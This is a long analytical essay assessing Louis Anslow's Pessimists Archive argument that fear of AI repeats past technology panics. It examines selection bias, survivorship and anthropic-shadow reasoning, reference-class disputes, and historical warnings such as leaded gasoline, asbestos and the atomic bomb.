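# Replies to Louis Anslow: Is AI Risk Different in Kind from Past Technology Panics?

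## Anslow's case that fear of AI repeats old panics

Louis Anslow is a writer and technologist who runs Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper reports about people's fears of things that were then new. Anslow thinks the present alarm about artificial intelligence belongs with the earlier alarms over telegrams, the Walkman and video games. Each of those was a technology panic, meaning that a new technology caused widespread alarm that later looked exaggerated. The panic analogy is the argument that fear of AI is probably mistaken because earlier fears of new technologies were. Many others make this argument, but Anslow has probably gathered more material for it than anyone else.

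People fear that AI will take jobs, fake videos and threaten artists' livelihoods, and Anslow has written about all of these fears. The fiercest dispute is over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those who take that risk seriously are thinking mostly of AI agents, which choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, and of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (The Daily Beast, March 2024), Anslow described such people as ideologues who believe AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity". This doesn't quite describe their worry, because a system that planned well towards a bad goal would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

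### What the archive collects

Pessimists Archive's stated aim is to educate people about the history of "technophobia and moral panics", on the theory that the best cure for fear of new things is "looking back at fear of the old". The project openly favors technology, and its backers support it in the name of "encouraging and defending technological progress".

Some posts in the Pessimists Archive newsletter are clippings labeled only with the paper, date and page. Others are short histories by Anslow with titles like "The Forgotten War on the Walkman". Anslow has also retold many of the stories for magazines. According to the summaries on Freethink's *Louis Anslow* page, people in the 1850s said telegrams spread misinformation and addicted the young, and when pagers were popular, some American cities and schools arrested students for carrying one. Big Think's *Louis Anslow* page also describes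 newspapers that blamed crossword puzzles for mental illness and even murder, and Americans of the early 1900s who thought teddy bears would stop girls from developing maternal instincts.

The archive of past panics contains very different kinds of cases, which matters when someone argues from it. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a new case is compared to estimate its odds, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. The base rate for AI changes a good deal depending on whether the reference class includes teddy bears or nuclear power. There is also an obvious danger of selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases picked in a way that favours one answer, because an archive of panics by design excludes alarms that proved justified.

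Some of the items are dismissals of a technology rather than alarms about it. One clipping, from the *Bismarck Tribune* of 20 January 1987, reported that students were leaving computing because the "fad fades". Another post describes how Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, once dismissed the personal computer. The people in these stories were wrong because they expected too little of a technology. These stories don't support the panic analogy, and if anything they should worry anyone confident that AI will never amount to much.

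Pessimists Archive has some well-known admirers. Its endorsements page quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds it "invaluable" for putting technology panics in perspective, though the remark doesn't mention AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applies the archive to AI in the essay *AI Will Save the World*, writing that the archive's history of such panics makes the pattern "vividly clear" and that "this present panic is not even the first for AI". The AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered on Twitter whether statements about human extinction would end up on the site once the current alarm "dies down".

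### A weak form and a strong form

These people are not all claiming the same thing. The panic analogy has a weak form, on which past error is a reason for doubt:

1. Many earlier technologies set off widespread alarm.
2. Much of that alarm later looked exaggerated.
3. Fear of AI resembles the earlier alarms in its language, its spokesmen and the harms it foretells.
4. So the record gives some reason to doubt fear of AI, which anyone judging the matter should weigh along with the evidence about AI itself.

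The strong form ends with a verdict, and it needs more to get there:

1. Alarms about new technologies have nearly always been false.
2. Fear of AI belongs in the same reference class, because AI has no special feature that makes an alarm about it more likely to be true.
3. No direct evidence about AI is strong enough to overturn the base rate.
4. So fear of AI is probably baseless.

Hardly anyone should object to the weak form of the argument, which is a reason to be cautious about one's own alarm. A person could accept all of it and still be very worried. The strong form would settle the question if its premises were true. Ng's remark is closer to the strong form, because Ng assumes the alarm will die down. So is Andreessen's, because calling the fear a panic implies that it is exaggerated. Pinker's remark supports the weak form at most.

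Even the strong form doesn't show that the risk from AI is small enough to dismiss. Suppose, to invent a number, that 95 of every 100 past alarms were false. Someone who knew nothing else about AI could then fairly say that the fear was probably baseless. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, argues against the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. But people who say 10 percent already agree that the catastrophe probably won't happen. Telling them that most alarms are false gives them little reason to change their minds, and a 5 percent chance of extinction would still be an enormous risk.

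Mueller could make a better reply by changing the reference class. Mueller's examples are prophecies of general ruin, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. No prophecy that humanity would end has come true, which gives the sceptic a much more favourable base rate. But using that base rate invites the charge of survivorship bias, a selection bias that arises because only the cases that survived can be seen. Nobody would be alive to count a prophecy of human extinction that had come true.

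### What Anslow has written about AI

Anslow's fullest attack on AI alarm is *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (The Daily Beast, 19 September 2023). It criticizes people who made their names warning about social media and then turned to AI when AI took over the headlines. Its main target is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris had said of social media, in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, that "no one ever said this about the bicycle", but social media users quickly pointed out that people had said such things.

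Alongside this episode, the article reproduces an October 2021 Twitter post by Pessimists Archive. The post's rule is that anyone judging a new technology must ask "How is it the same?" as well as "How is it different this time?" The rule is a good one, but it supports only the weak form, because it requires a comparison without settling the result. It also still requires people to ask what is different, so a critic who replies that AI differs from the bicycle in a way relevant to the danger is following Anslow's rule.

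Much of the article is about Harris's credibility rather than history. Harris had publicised a claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction. Anslow traces the number to one survey question, which 3 percent of the 4,271 experts contacted answered. Anslow also cites Harris's earlier claim that reading a single email makes the liver dump glucose and cholesterol into the blood. These are fair criticisms of Harris's reliability, but they don't apply to people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton came to the subject by building the technology and, unlike Harris, had no earlier career warning about social media.

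The more important part of Anslow's case is that false alarms do harm. Anslow blames excessive caution for three disasters of the past half-century. Opponents of nuclear power obstructed its growth, and carbon emissions rose. Panic about overpopulation led to forced sterilisations in China. Anslow also holds campaigners against genetically modified crops partly responsible for millions of children in poor countries going blind or dying. Anslow gives no figures separating the effect of the alarm from other causes, so the examples are weaker evidence than their scale suggests. But the general point, that caution has its own dangers if warnings can kill people, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

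A precaution makes sense roughly when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* is the loss the precaution would then prevent, and *C* is the loss the precaution would itself cause. Past panics are a reason to lower *p*, and past cases of harmful caution are a reason to raise *C*, so together they make a stronger case against precaution than either does alone. But if *L* is the loss of the whole human future, *p* can fall a long way before *p* × *L* drops below *C*.

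Anslow sees the difficulty, and complains in The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* (November 2023) that with extinction stories "almost everything is worth sacrificing to avoid it". The same article states the strong form of the case more plainly than anything else Anslow has written on AI, calling the risks of superintelligence "purely theoretical and fictional" and "nothing more than a popular sci-fi trope". If *p* is zero, the size of *L* doesn't matter. But a danger's appearance in science fiction is no evidence against it. Old news clippings can't show that *p* is zero either, and the article gives no technical argument that it is.

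Anslow's point about caution is strongest when it draws on the interview that prompted his article. In it, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work started much of the modern debate about AI risk, said that public alarm might become "like a big wrecking ball" and end in a ban lasting centuries. "It would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence," he added. A permanent ban could itself count as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, in which case both developing AI and banning it would carry an existential risk. This argument requires only that alarm could plausibly lead to so lasting a ban, not that superintelligence is fiction. Bostrom thought such a ban unlikely, and by Anslow's own account still considered concern about AI slightly too low, which fits poorly with a headline about doomers who admit to going too far.

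### McKenzie's comparison with Paul Ehrlich

The most elaborate historical parallel in the archive's newsletter comes from a guest writer, Archie McKenzie. His *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023) compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, forecast mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). McKenzie quotes them side by side to show how alike they sound, then points out that after Ehrlich's warning the world's population grew from three and a half billion to over eight billion without the famines he had forecast.

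McKenzie concludes with the strong form of the argument, without hedging: "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich". But Ehrlich's failed prediction is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is wrong. Ehrlich's error was about food. McKenzie says that agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled, which has no bearing on how a superintelligence would behave. Overpopulation also isn't a technology, so McKenzie has switched, without saying so, from the reference class of technology panics to one of famous doomsayers.

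McKenzie seems to know that the parallel isn't enough, because the essay also contains objections to Yudkowsky's reasoning. Yudkowsky had likened a human fight against a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top engine. McKenzie answers that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a computer can play against itself millions of times. McKenzie also says that Yudkowsky assumes there are no diminishing returns to intelligence, and doubts that anyone was close to building such a system. That doubt, expressed in March 2023, was itself a forecast about technology. With these objections, McKenzie tries to establish the strong form's third premise, and their strength doesn't depend on the comparison with Ehrlich.

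The essay's most serious argument is about the harm that predictions of doom can do when people believe them. McKenzie writes that the governments of India and China took up Ehrlich's ideas, leading to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, with backing from institutions such as the World Bank. McKenzie doesn't trace the steps from Ehrlich's book to either policy. McKenzie sees "grim echoes" in the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month halt to training powerful AI systems, and argues that a halt would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved. The essay closes by demanding that prophets of doom name a date after which they will admit error.

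### Interviews, recent writing and replies

Anslow has also made the case in podcast interviews. In *The only AI fear to take seriously*, Stephen McBride of the Rational Optimist Society, a group that promotes optimism about technology, introduces one of these interviews by saying that panic over AI "is nothing new". McBride's notes mention a "Frankenstein fallacy" and a framework of "Three P's" that "predicts every tech panic in history", but don't define either. A framework that predicts when people will panic would not by itself show which of their fears are false.

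The title of that episode refers to one AI fear to take seriously, which suggests that Anslow doesn't think all fear of AI is baseless. McBride also lists advice on how to "predict real tech risks more accurately", but the notes don't name the one serious fear. *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech*, McBride's notes for a second interview, lists seven groups that hold back new technology and a discussion of why "fear-mongers never pay for being wrong". The commentator Rob Tracinski talked with Anslow about false nostalgia for the past and a "Black Mirror fallacy", named after the dystopian television series. Tracinski's *Luddite Populism* doesn't define the fallacy.

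Anslow's recent writing on AI is milder than the 2023 articles. In October 2026 the newsletter carried a piece by Anslow on a 1976 computer proof that set off a fierce debate among mathematicians about what a proof is. The summary ends with a question about whether this reminds readers of anything. Earlier pieces work the same way. In one, Anslow recalls that the US government once classed an Apple desktop computer as a munition, and asks whether today's AI rules will look as dated. Such questions support only the weak form.

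Other writers made stronger claims in the autumn of 2026. The Irish technology journalist Niall Kitson wrote that "some kind of unnecessary and overblown existential panic" comes with any new technology. This is the first premise of the strong form without exceptions, so a single justified alarm would refute it. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, cites 1940s newspapers that described the first electronic computers as a monster that might soon take control. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, concluded from history that technology makes lives "better, not worse". This too is close to the strong form, although a technology can improve most lives and still carry a serious risk.

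Very few people seem to have answered Anslow or Pessimists Archive by name. One reader did so in a comment on the archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Anslow's 2023 post about the mathematician Norbert Wiener's early warnings. The reader argues that a long history of such warnings is, if anything, evidence that the concern is well grounded, and that Wiener's generation underestimated how hard it would be to build human-level AI. On this view, the early warnings were premature, and their failure so far is weak evidence about what will happen once human-level AI exists. Writers on AI safety have developed this reply and others at length, but most were answering other people's versions of the panic analogy and do not mention Anslow.

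## What a collection of failed warnings can prove

In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote a long essay attacking the panic analogy. The essay responds to an online thread about coffee and never mentions Anslow, but the thread's argument has the same structure as the strong form of the analogy: people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. Alexander calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and can't understand why intelligent people find it convincing.

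### Alexander's essay on coffee

Alexander usually replies that other fears came true, and asks why AI should resemble the ones that didn't. To show how little a single example proves, he gives the argument that someone once wrongly believed halibut weren't fish, so AI must be a fish too. Nobody would accept this, and Alexander can't see why the argument is any better when the example is a failed warning about coffee.

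Alexander then looks for a better argument that people might have in mind. They might mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or they might mean that prophecies of the end of the world always fail, but people who warned of overpopulation expected many deaths, not everyone's. Alexander says that prophecies of mass death have come true, and gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples. One reader said a friend would probably object that nobody predicted these far enough ahead. The objection is fair, because a disaster counts as a successful warning only if someone predicted it.

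Alexander notices that his own side also argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Russell uses the story to warn against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. Put unkindly, he argues that because people were wrong about one supposedly impossible thing, they may be wrong about another. Alexander liked the story when he first heard it, but he struggles to say why it is any better than the one about coffee.

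One example can refute a claim of certainty. Rutherford's mistake is a problem for anyone completely sure that superintelligence is impossible, as a false alarm about coffee would be for anyone who thought every alarm was true. Few people are that certain, though, and someone who expects to lose the lottery needn't change their mind on hearing about a winner. But sometimes the argument needs only one counterexample, as with Harris's remark about the bicycle.

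An example can also stand in for many others. Someone who brings up the coffee panic may want the listener to also remember the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and to conclude that alarms are usually false. Alexander replies that this works only if false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, such as leaded gasoline. He describes proving this as "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'", but admits that requiring such proof would rule out most public argument.

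The demand is reasonable but not quite the right one, because what matters for AI is the share of *warnings* that proved true. A true warning counts even if only a few people gave it and everyone else ignored it. Dangers that nobody foresaw suggest that people worry too little, but they don't count towards this share. Neither Pessimists Archive nor Alexander's list of ignored dangers provides it.

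Alexander's readers defended the analogy better than he did. One of them imagined a person who hears one expert argue brilliantly that AI will kill everyone, and another argue just as brilliantly that it won't. The listener can't find the mistake in either argument, but knows that a great many people have predicted the end of the world and that it hasn't ended. It's quite sensible for that listener to lean towards the less strange conclusion. But this is a rule for people who can't judge the arguments, and it doesn't show whether the arguments are good.

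Another reader, who didn't endorse the argument, began with the old complaint, often attributed to Plato, that the young are getting worse. If the old say this in every generation, whatever the young are actually like, then the complaint isn't evidence that the young are getting worse, and we need proper measurements. Fear of technology might work the same way. An alarm is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to raise it when the danger is real, and an archive full of harmless things that frightened people suggests that people are easily alarmed.

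The best use of Anslow's material is probably to argue that public alarm about AI deserves very little weight. Even if that argument succeeded, it would give us no reason to think AI is safer than it seemed before anyone was alarmed, and it would not answer the technical arguments for AI risk.

### Selection bias in an archive of false alarms

Alexander's comparison to the war in Ukraine comes closest to the main problem. Suppose someone says that Russia will win because it has good tanks. This is slight evidence for a Russian victory if the speaker picked tanks at random from a hundred things that matter in a war, but almost no evidence if they went looking for something in Russia's favour, because they would have found something whichever side was stronger.

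A short calculation shows how much this matters for warnings. Suppose a researcher draws 20 past warnings at random and all prove false. We can compare how likely that result would be under two possible base rates of true warnings.

- If 5 percent of warnings are true, the chance of drawing 20 false ones is 0.95^20, or about 0.36.
- If 40 percent are true, the chance is 0.6^20, or about 0.000037.

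The result is about 9,800 times more likely if the rate is 5 percent, which is overwhelming evidence for that rate. But if a collector picked the 20 warnings *because* they were false, the probability that all 20 are false is 1 at either rate. The ratio is then also 1, so the collection is no evidence about which rate is right.

Real collectors may be less strict than that. Suppose a true warning is a tenth as likely as a false one to get into the archive, a figure invented for illustration. Even if 40 percent of all warnings were true, only about 6 percent of those in the archive would be. The chance of finding 20 false ones in a row would be about 0.28, compared with 0.90 if the real rate were 5 percent. The ratio between those chances drops from 9,800 to roughly 3. A larger archive would raise it again, but only if true warnings had some chance of getting in and someone knew how large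 that chance was.

Pessimists Archive must be close to the strict case. It shows that there have been many false alarms, but it can't show what fraction of alarms were false, and the strong form's first premise is a claim about that fraction.

Even a fair sample of this size would leave much of the dispute open, because much of the argument about AI and extinction is over probabilities of roughly 5 to 10 percent. If twenty warnings drawn at random all proved false, that would favour a 5 percent rate of true warnings over a 10 percent rate by a factor of only about 3.

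### Survivorship bias and the anthropic shadow

The record of failed extinction warnings is also subject to survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to record one that came true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this point to argue against dismissing new predictions of doom because the old ones failed. It argues that, for all anyone knows, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

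The post draws on Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, a paper mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that nobody could observe, because it would have left no observers. The paper gives a simple model. Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe struck during some past period, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity survives such a catastrophe. The probability that survivors find a catastrophe in their own past is then

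*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Ćirković and colleagues set *P*, the probability of a catastrophe, at 0.5 and *Q*, the probability of surviving one, at 0.1. In a hypothetical set of 200 inhabited planets with those odds, catastrophe strikes 100 and wipes out 90. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only 10 have a catastrophe in their history. The survivors see a rate of one in eleven instead of the real one in two, so their history understates the danger by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly kill everyone. *We live in the luckiest timeline* goes further, arguing that humanity's survival so far gives "basically zero insight" into existential risk in general.

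The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this reasoning overlooks the evidence that survival itself provides. People on dangerous planets mostly die, so having survived for a long time is a sign that one's planet is safe. Survivors do tend to have had fewer catastrophes than the real odds would suggest, but according to Thomas the two effects cancel, and the rate that survivors observe is a fair estimate of the real one.

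*Against anthropic shadow* makes the point with Russian roulette. Suppose a player picks one of two six-chamber revolvers without knowing which is which. One holds one bullet and the other holds five (the numbers are only for illustration). The player pulls the trigger once and survives. The player is now five times as likely to have picked the safer gun as the other one, even though they would not have lived to observe the other result.

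Thomas's version replaces the catastrophes with a coin. Jacob flips it many times to find out how often it lands heads, and each time it does, his dog has a fixed chance of barking. The dog never barks. Because Jacob has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, and he should trust his count. The silence would suggest that there were few heads if he hadn't been watching the coin. Heads stand for eruptions and barks for extinctions, and Thomas argues that replacing the dog with a danger to Jacob's own existence doesn't change the reasoning.

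To explain why survivorship bias seems so obviously relevant, Thomas considers a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten centenarians whether or not the diet helped. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Humanity's case isn't exactly like either example, but Thomas thinks its long survival is informative, as it is in the second.

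Thomas acknowledges that the argument rests on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. In an online discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Alexander had trouble following the argument and asked what it would imply about fine-tuning, the puzzle of why physical conditions suit life so well. *Against anthropic shadow* suggests an answer, which is that observers can explain their luck by selection only if many worlds exist, so that some world was likely to be lucky.

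Thomas's argument seems stronger, because people should use all their evidence, including the fact that they are alive. But this helps the sceptic about AI less than it may seem to. Humanity's survival is evidence that the dangers it has already faced were rarely fatal. None of those dangers was a superintelligence, so surviving them is very little evidence about how dangerous one would be.

Another, simpler objection to the survivorship reply is that smaller disasters leave witnesses. If catastrophes able to kill everyone had been common, there should have been many that nearly did. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* wrote that, on current scientific understanding, there were few if any near misses. Ćirković and colleagues mention one candidate, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have cut the human population to about a thousand. The commenter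 also suggested that people in a much more dangerous world might still see a history like ours, but then worried that this reply was "too clever".

*We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* tries to measure the effect by simulating 100,000 worlds, where random disasters kill anywhere from 2 percent of the population to all of it. An average inhabitant who estimates the risks from their own world's history gets most of them nearly right, and the distortion is "surprisingly small" except for disasters that kill everyone. When disasters can also do lasting damage to a world's growth, inhabitants estimate the chance of the worst survivable ones at about half its true value. The author suspects that the real effect is larger, but the model doesn't support the idea that history is worthless.

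The same post notes that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, with estimates that it would kill around 70 percent of humanity. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* agrees that the more people would survive such a war, the less survivorship explains why nobody remembers one. So Morgenthau's failed forecast of nuclear war, which Mueller cites, is real evidence against similar forecasts. Survivorship bias is irrelevant to most of Anslow's cases, such as the Walkman, because the feared harm would have left plenty of people alive to report it.

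### The dispute over reference classes

Even a fair sample has to be drawn from some class of events. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that any single event belongs to many such reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014).

AI fits into at least three reference classes. The base rate of catastrophe is low if AI belongs with new technologies, and lower still if warnings about it belong with predictions of doom or salvation. On the forum LessWrong, a user called taw once proposed the class of all beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", and gave it a success rate of zero. But AI might also belong to a much more frightening class, the arrival of a more capable species. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) asks what share of existing species die out when that happens, and counts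 the large animals that vanished soon after humans reached their lands.

Freitas Groff takes a weighted average of several reference classes, and gives some less weight on intuition. This is more honest than using only one class. But people can still disagree about the weights, because someone who thinks AI is just another technology will give the species class a weight near zero.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". His *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) replied to taw and to the economist Robin Hanson, who used yet another reference class. Hanson compared AI with four earlier jumps in the speed of growth, brought by animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He points out that whatever happens, someone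 will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

The title refers to a distinction from research on forecasting. Taking the outside view means estimating from how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means estimating from the details of the particular case. The outside view is clearly more accurate for some questions. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had usually finished such work in the past, they said one day before. The old cases predict the new one because the same student is doing the same kind of work. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

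The panic analogy lacks this feature. Teddy bears, pagers and nuclear power did not come from one barrel, and they differ from each other about as much as AI differs from any of them. A high rate of false alarms about them might reflect something common to all human fear, in which case it would carry over to AI, or it might only reflect that things like teddy bears are harmless.

Hanson objected in the comments that it was unfair to say he was trying to end the argument. He thought people should compare their abstractions openly, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and ask how well each had worked before. This is a good reply, because Yudkowsky still relies on a causal story about AI when he refuses every reference class, and other people's causal stories about the far future have often been wrong.

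Part of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) found people using it for almost anything, including trusting the crowd or feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction, and guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. Proper reference class forecasting has a good record, and Kokotajlo complains that people use that record to justify looser methods. Kokotajlo describes an analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards", with fewer cases and weaker similarities.

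By that standard, the panic analogy is rightly called an analogy. Anslow has many cases, but nobody has sampled them fairly or shown that they closely resemble AI. The comparison with a new species is also an analogy, and Kokotajlo, who leans towards it in one of the post's sample sentences, presents it only as one. One critical reviewer thought a permanent ban on the phrase went too far, because looking at past cases had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. The milder advice to state which method one is using would be enough here.

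### Testing the claim that AI is different

If people may reject any comparison with the past, what could ever show that their fear is mistaken? *But AI is Different*, an essay posted on Substack and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, presses this question. It argues that the case for existential risk from AI depends on the premise that AI differs in kind from everything before it, and it gives three examples:

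- **Control.** Sceptics say that societies have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. Believers answer that those people had human goals and limited power.
- **Optimization.** Sceptics say that humans and chimpanzees don't pursue any single goal to the limit. Believers answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.
- **Self-improvement.** Sceptics say that progress depends on building more computing hardware. Believers answer that a better system would get around the shortage.

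In each exchange the sceptic cites real-world evidence, and the believer answers by imagining a future system powerful enough to make that evidence irrelevant. In one version, which the essay calls "reference-class escape", the believer says superintelligence lies outside every sample. The essay argues that well-informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1 percent to 50 percent because no observation can change the belief. It adds that historians with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

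In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant proposed treating claims of uniqueness as a reference class, by collecting every case in which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it and counting how often the event happened. The other refused, arguing that if no class is obvious "you can't make one up". The refusal seems too quick. A fair count would be hard, for all the reasons that apply to Anslow's archive, but people have often declared that the old rules no longer applied, and it would be useful to know how often they were right.

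*But AI is Different* is right about anyone who says only that AI is unlike the past, because that protects the fear from evidence without giving a reason for it. The criticism is weaker against people who say *how* AI is different and what should follow. In the third example, if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI and progress still moves only as fast as new hardware arrives, that counts against the believer's answer. Much faster progress in that case would count against the sceptic's answer. Both sides can make such predictions before a superintelligence exists.

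A commenter on the essay argued that electricity and television not automating all intellectual work is weak evidence about AI, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. The same commenter thought history was a good guide to how quickly AI would spread through the economy. So a past case can be informative about one question and nearly useless for another. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar complaint about the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology. AI's effects may well arrive gradually, as those of earlier inventions did, and still end up being very different.

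The sharpest reply came from an AI agent that posts under the name Luci. Luci argued that if an unprecedented system is so hard to reason about, confidently grouping AI with past panics is as unjustified as confidently exempting it. Luci concluded that the resulting uncertainty is wide and, with so much at stake, a reason for caution. The argument against confidence is sound, and it counts against McKenzie's certainty that history will prove Yudkowsky wrong. The argument for caution needs more support, because the harm that caution does is uncertain too, and a ban on AI that lasted for centuries would also be unprecedented.

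## How past warnings turned out

People who reply to the panic analogy often name warnings that proved right, such as those about leaded gasoline, asbestos and nuclear weapons. Choosing warnings because they came true introduces the same selection bias as collecting false alarms, so these examples can't show how often warnings are right. But they do show what a correct warning looked like at the time and how long people took to accept it.

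### Lead, asbestos and the bomb

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923, after General Motors researchers found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died from handling the compound. Newspapers called the fuel "loony gas", and New York City banned it. At a government conference the following May, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned that the exhaust would harm the public too. Henderson expected the poisoning to come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. The manufacturers answered that nobody had proved any danger to the public. A government committee then found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed.

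Henderson was right. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), industry and the researchers it paid were the main source of information about leaded gasoline for decades. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. Lead damages children's brains, and the level in their blood fell quickly after countries began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s.

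In 1950, a list of false alarms about technology could reasonably have included the warnings about leaded gasoline. The press had panicked, an official inquiry had seen no need for a ban, and millions of people were driving on the fuel without obvious harm.

The response to asbestos took even longer. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths at a single textile factory. Britain didn't regulate the dust until 1931, and manufacturers spent decades disputing or hiding the evidence that it caused cancer. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report, and asbestos diseases still kill roughly 200,000 people a year worldwide. Even the Scientific Alliance, a British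 group hostile to precautionary regulation, accepts in a review for Cambridge Network that the failure to recognise the danger cost lives, though it thinks a total ban went too far.

Either lead or asbestos is enough to refute Kitson's claim that every new technology brings an overblown panic. But both were already injuring workers when the warnings began, and the experts based their arguments on people who had fallen ill or died. Nobody has that kind of evidence for human extinction from AI, so these cases are a better precedent for complaints about harm that AI is already doing.

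The warnings about nuclear weapons are a closer match, because they began as pure theory. Szilard worked out in 1933 how a chain reaction might release atomic energy, years before anyone had produced one. He assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret, and in 1939 he urged other physicists to stop publishing their results. In June 1945 he and six colleagues on the American bomb project, led by James Franck, signed the Franck Report. It warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly, and that an arms race would begin in earnest as soon as the bomb's existence became public. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on people. A panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

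The Franck Report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and by the 1980s the world had some 70,000 warheads. The report's forecast was much more accurate than Groves's. It's less clear that the demonstration the report proposed would have prevented the arms race, because Soviet scientists had begun work before Hiroshima and had help from spies.

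The nuclear war that many people feared has not happened. Deterrence and treaties may have prevented it, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked. Theory was useful for predicting what the weapon could do and how quickly rivals would build it, but much less useful for predicting whether anyone would start a nuclear war. Someone who worries about AI can fairly cite Szilard against the claim that a warning without precedent must be fantasy, and a sceptic can fairly answer that the worst part of the nuclear warning has not come true in eighty years.

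### A count of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner came closest to a systematic count of false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report. They searched for cases in health and environmental policy where someone had accused regulators of acting on a danger that didn't exist. They found 88, mostly in a few works by critics of regulation, and compared each with the latest scientific reviews. They classed only four as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists were at least 67 percent confident that it wasn't real.

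| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics had put forward all 88 cases as false alarms, so if anything the sample should contain unusually few real dangers. Almost a third were real anyway. Because of how the cases were chosen, that share isn't a base rate for warnings in general. People who list foolish fears evidently make mistakes, and sometimes draw up their lists too early, so the more serious items in any such archive are worth checking.

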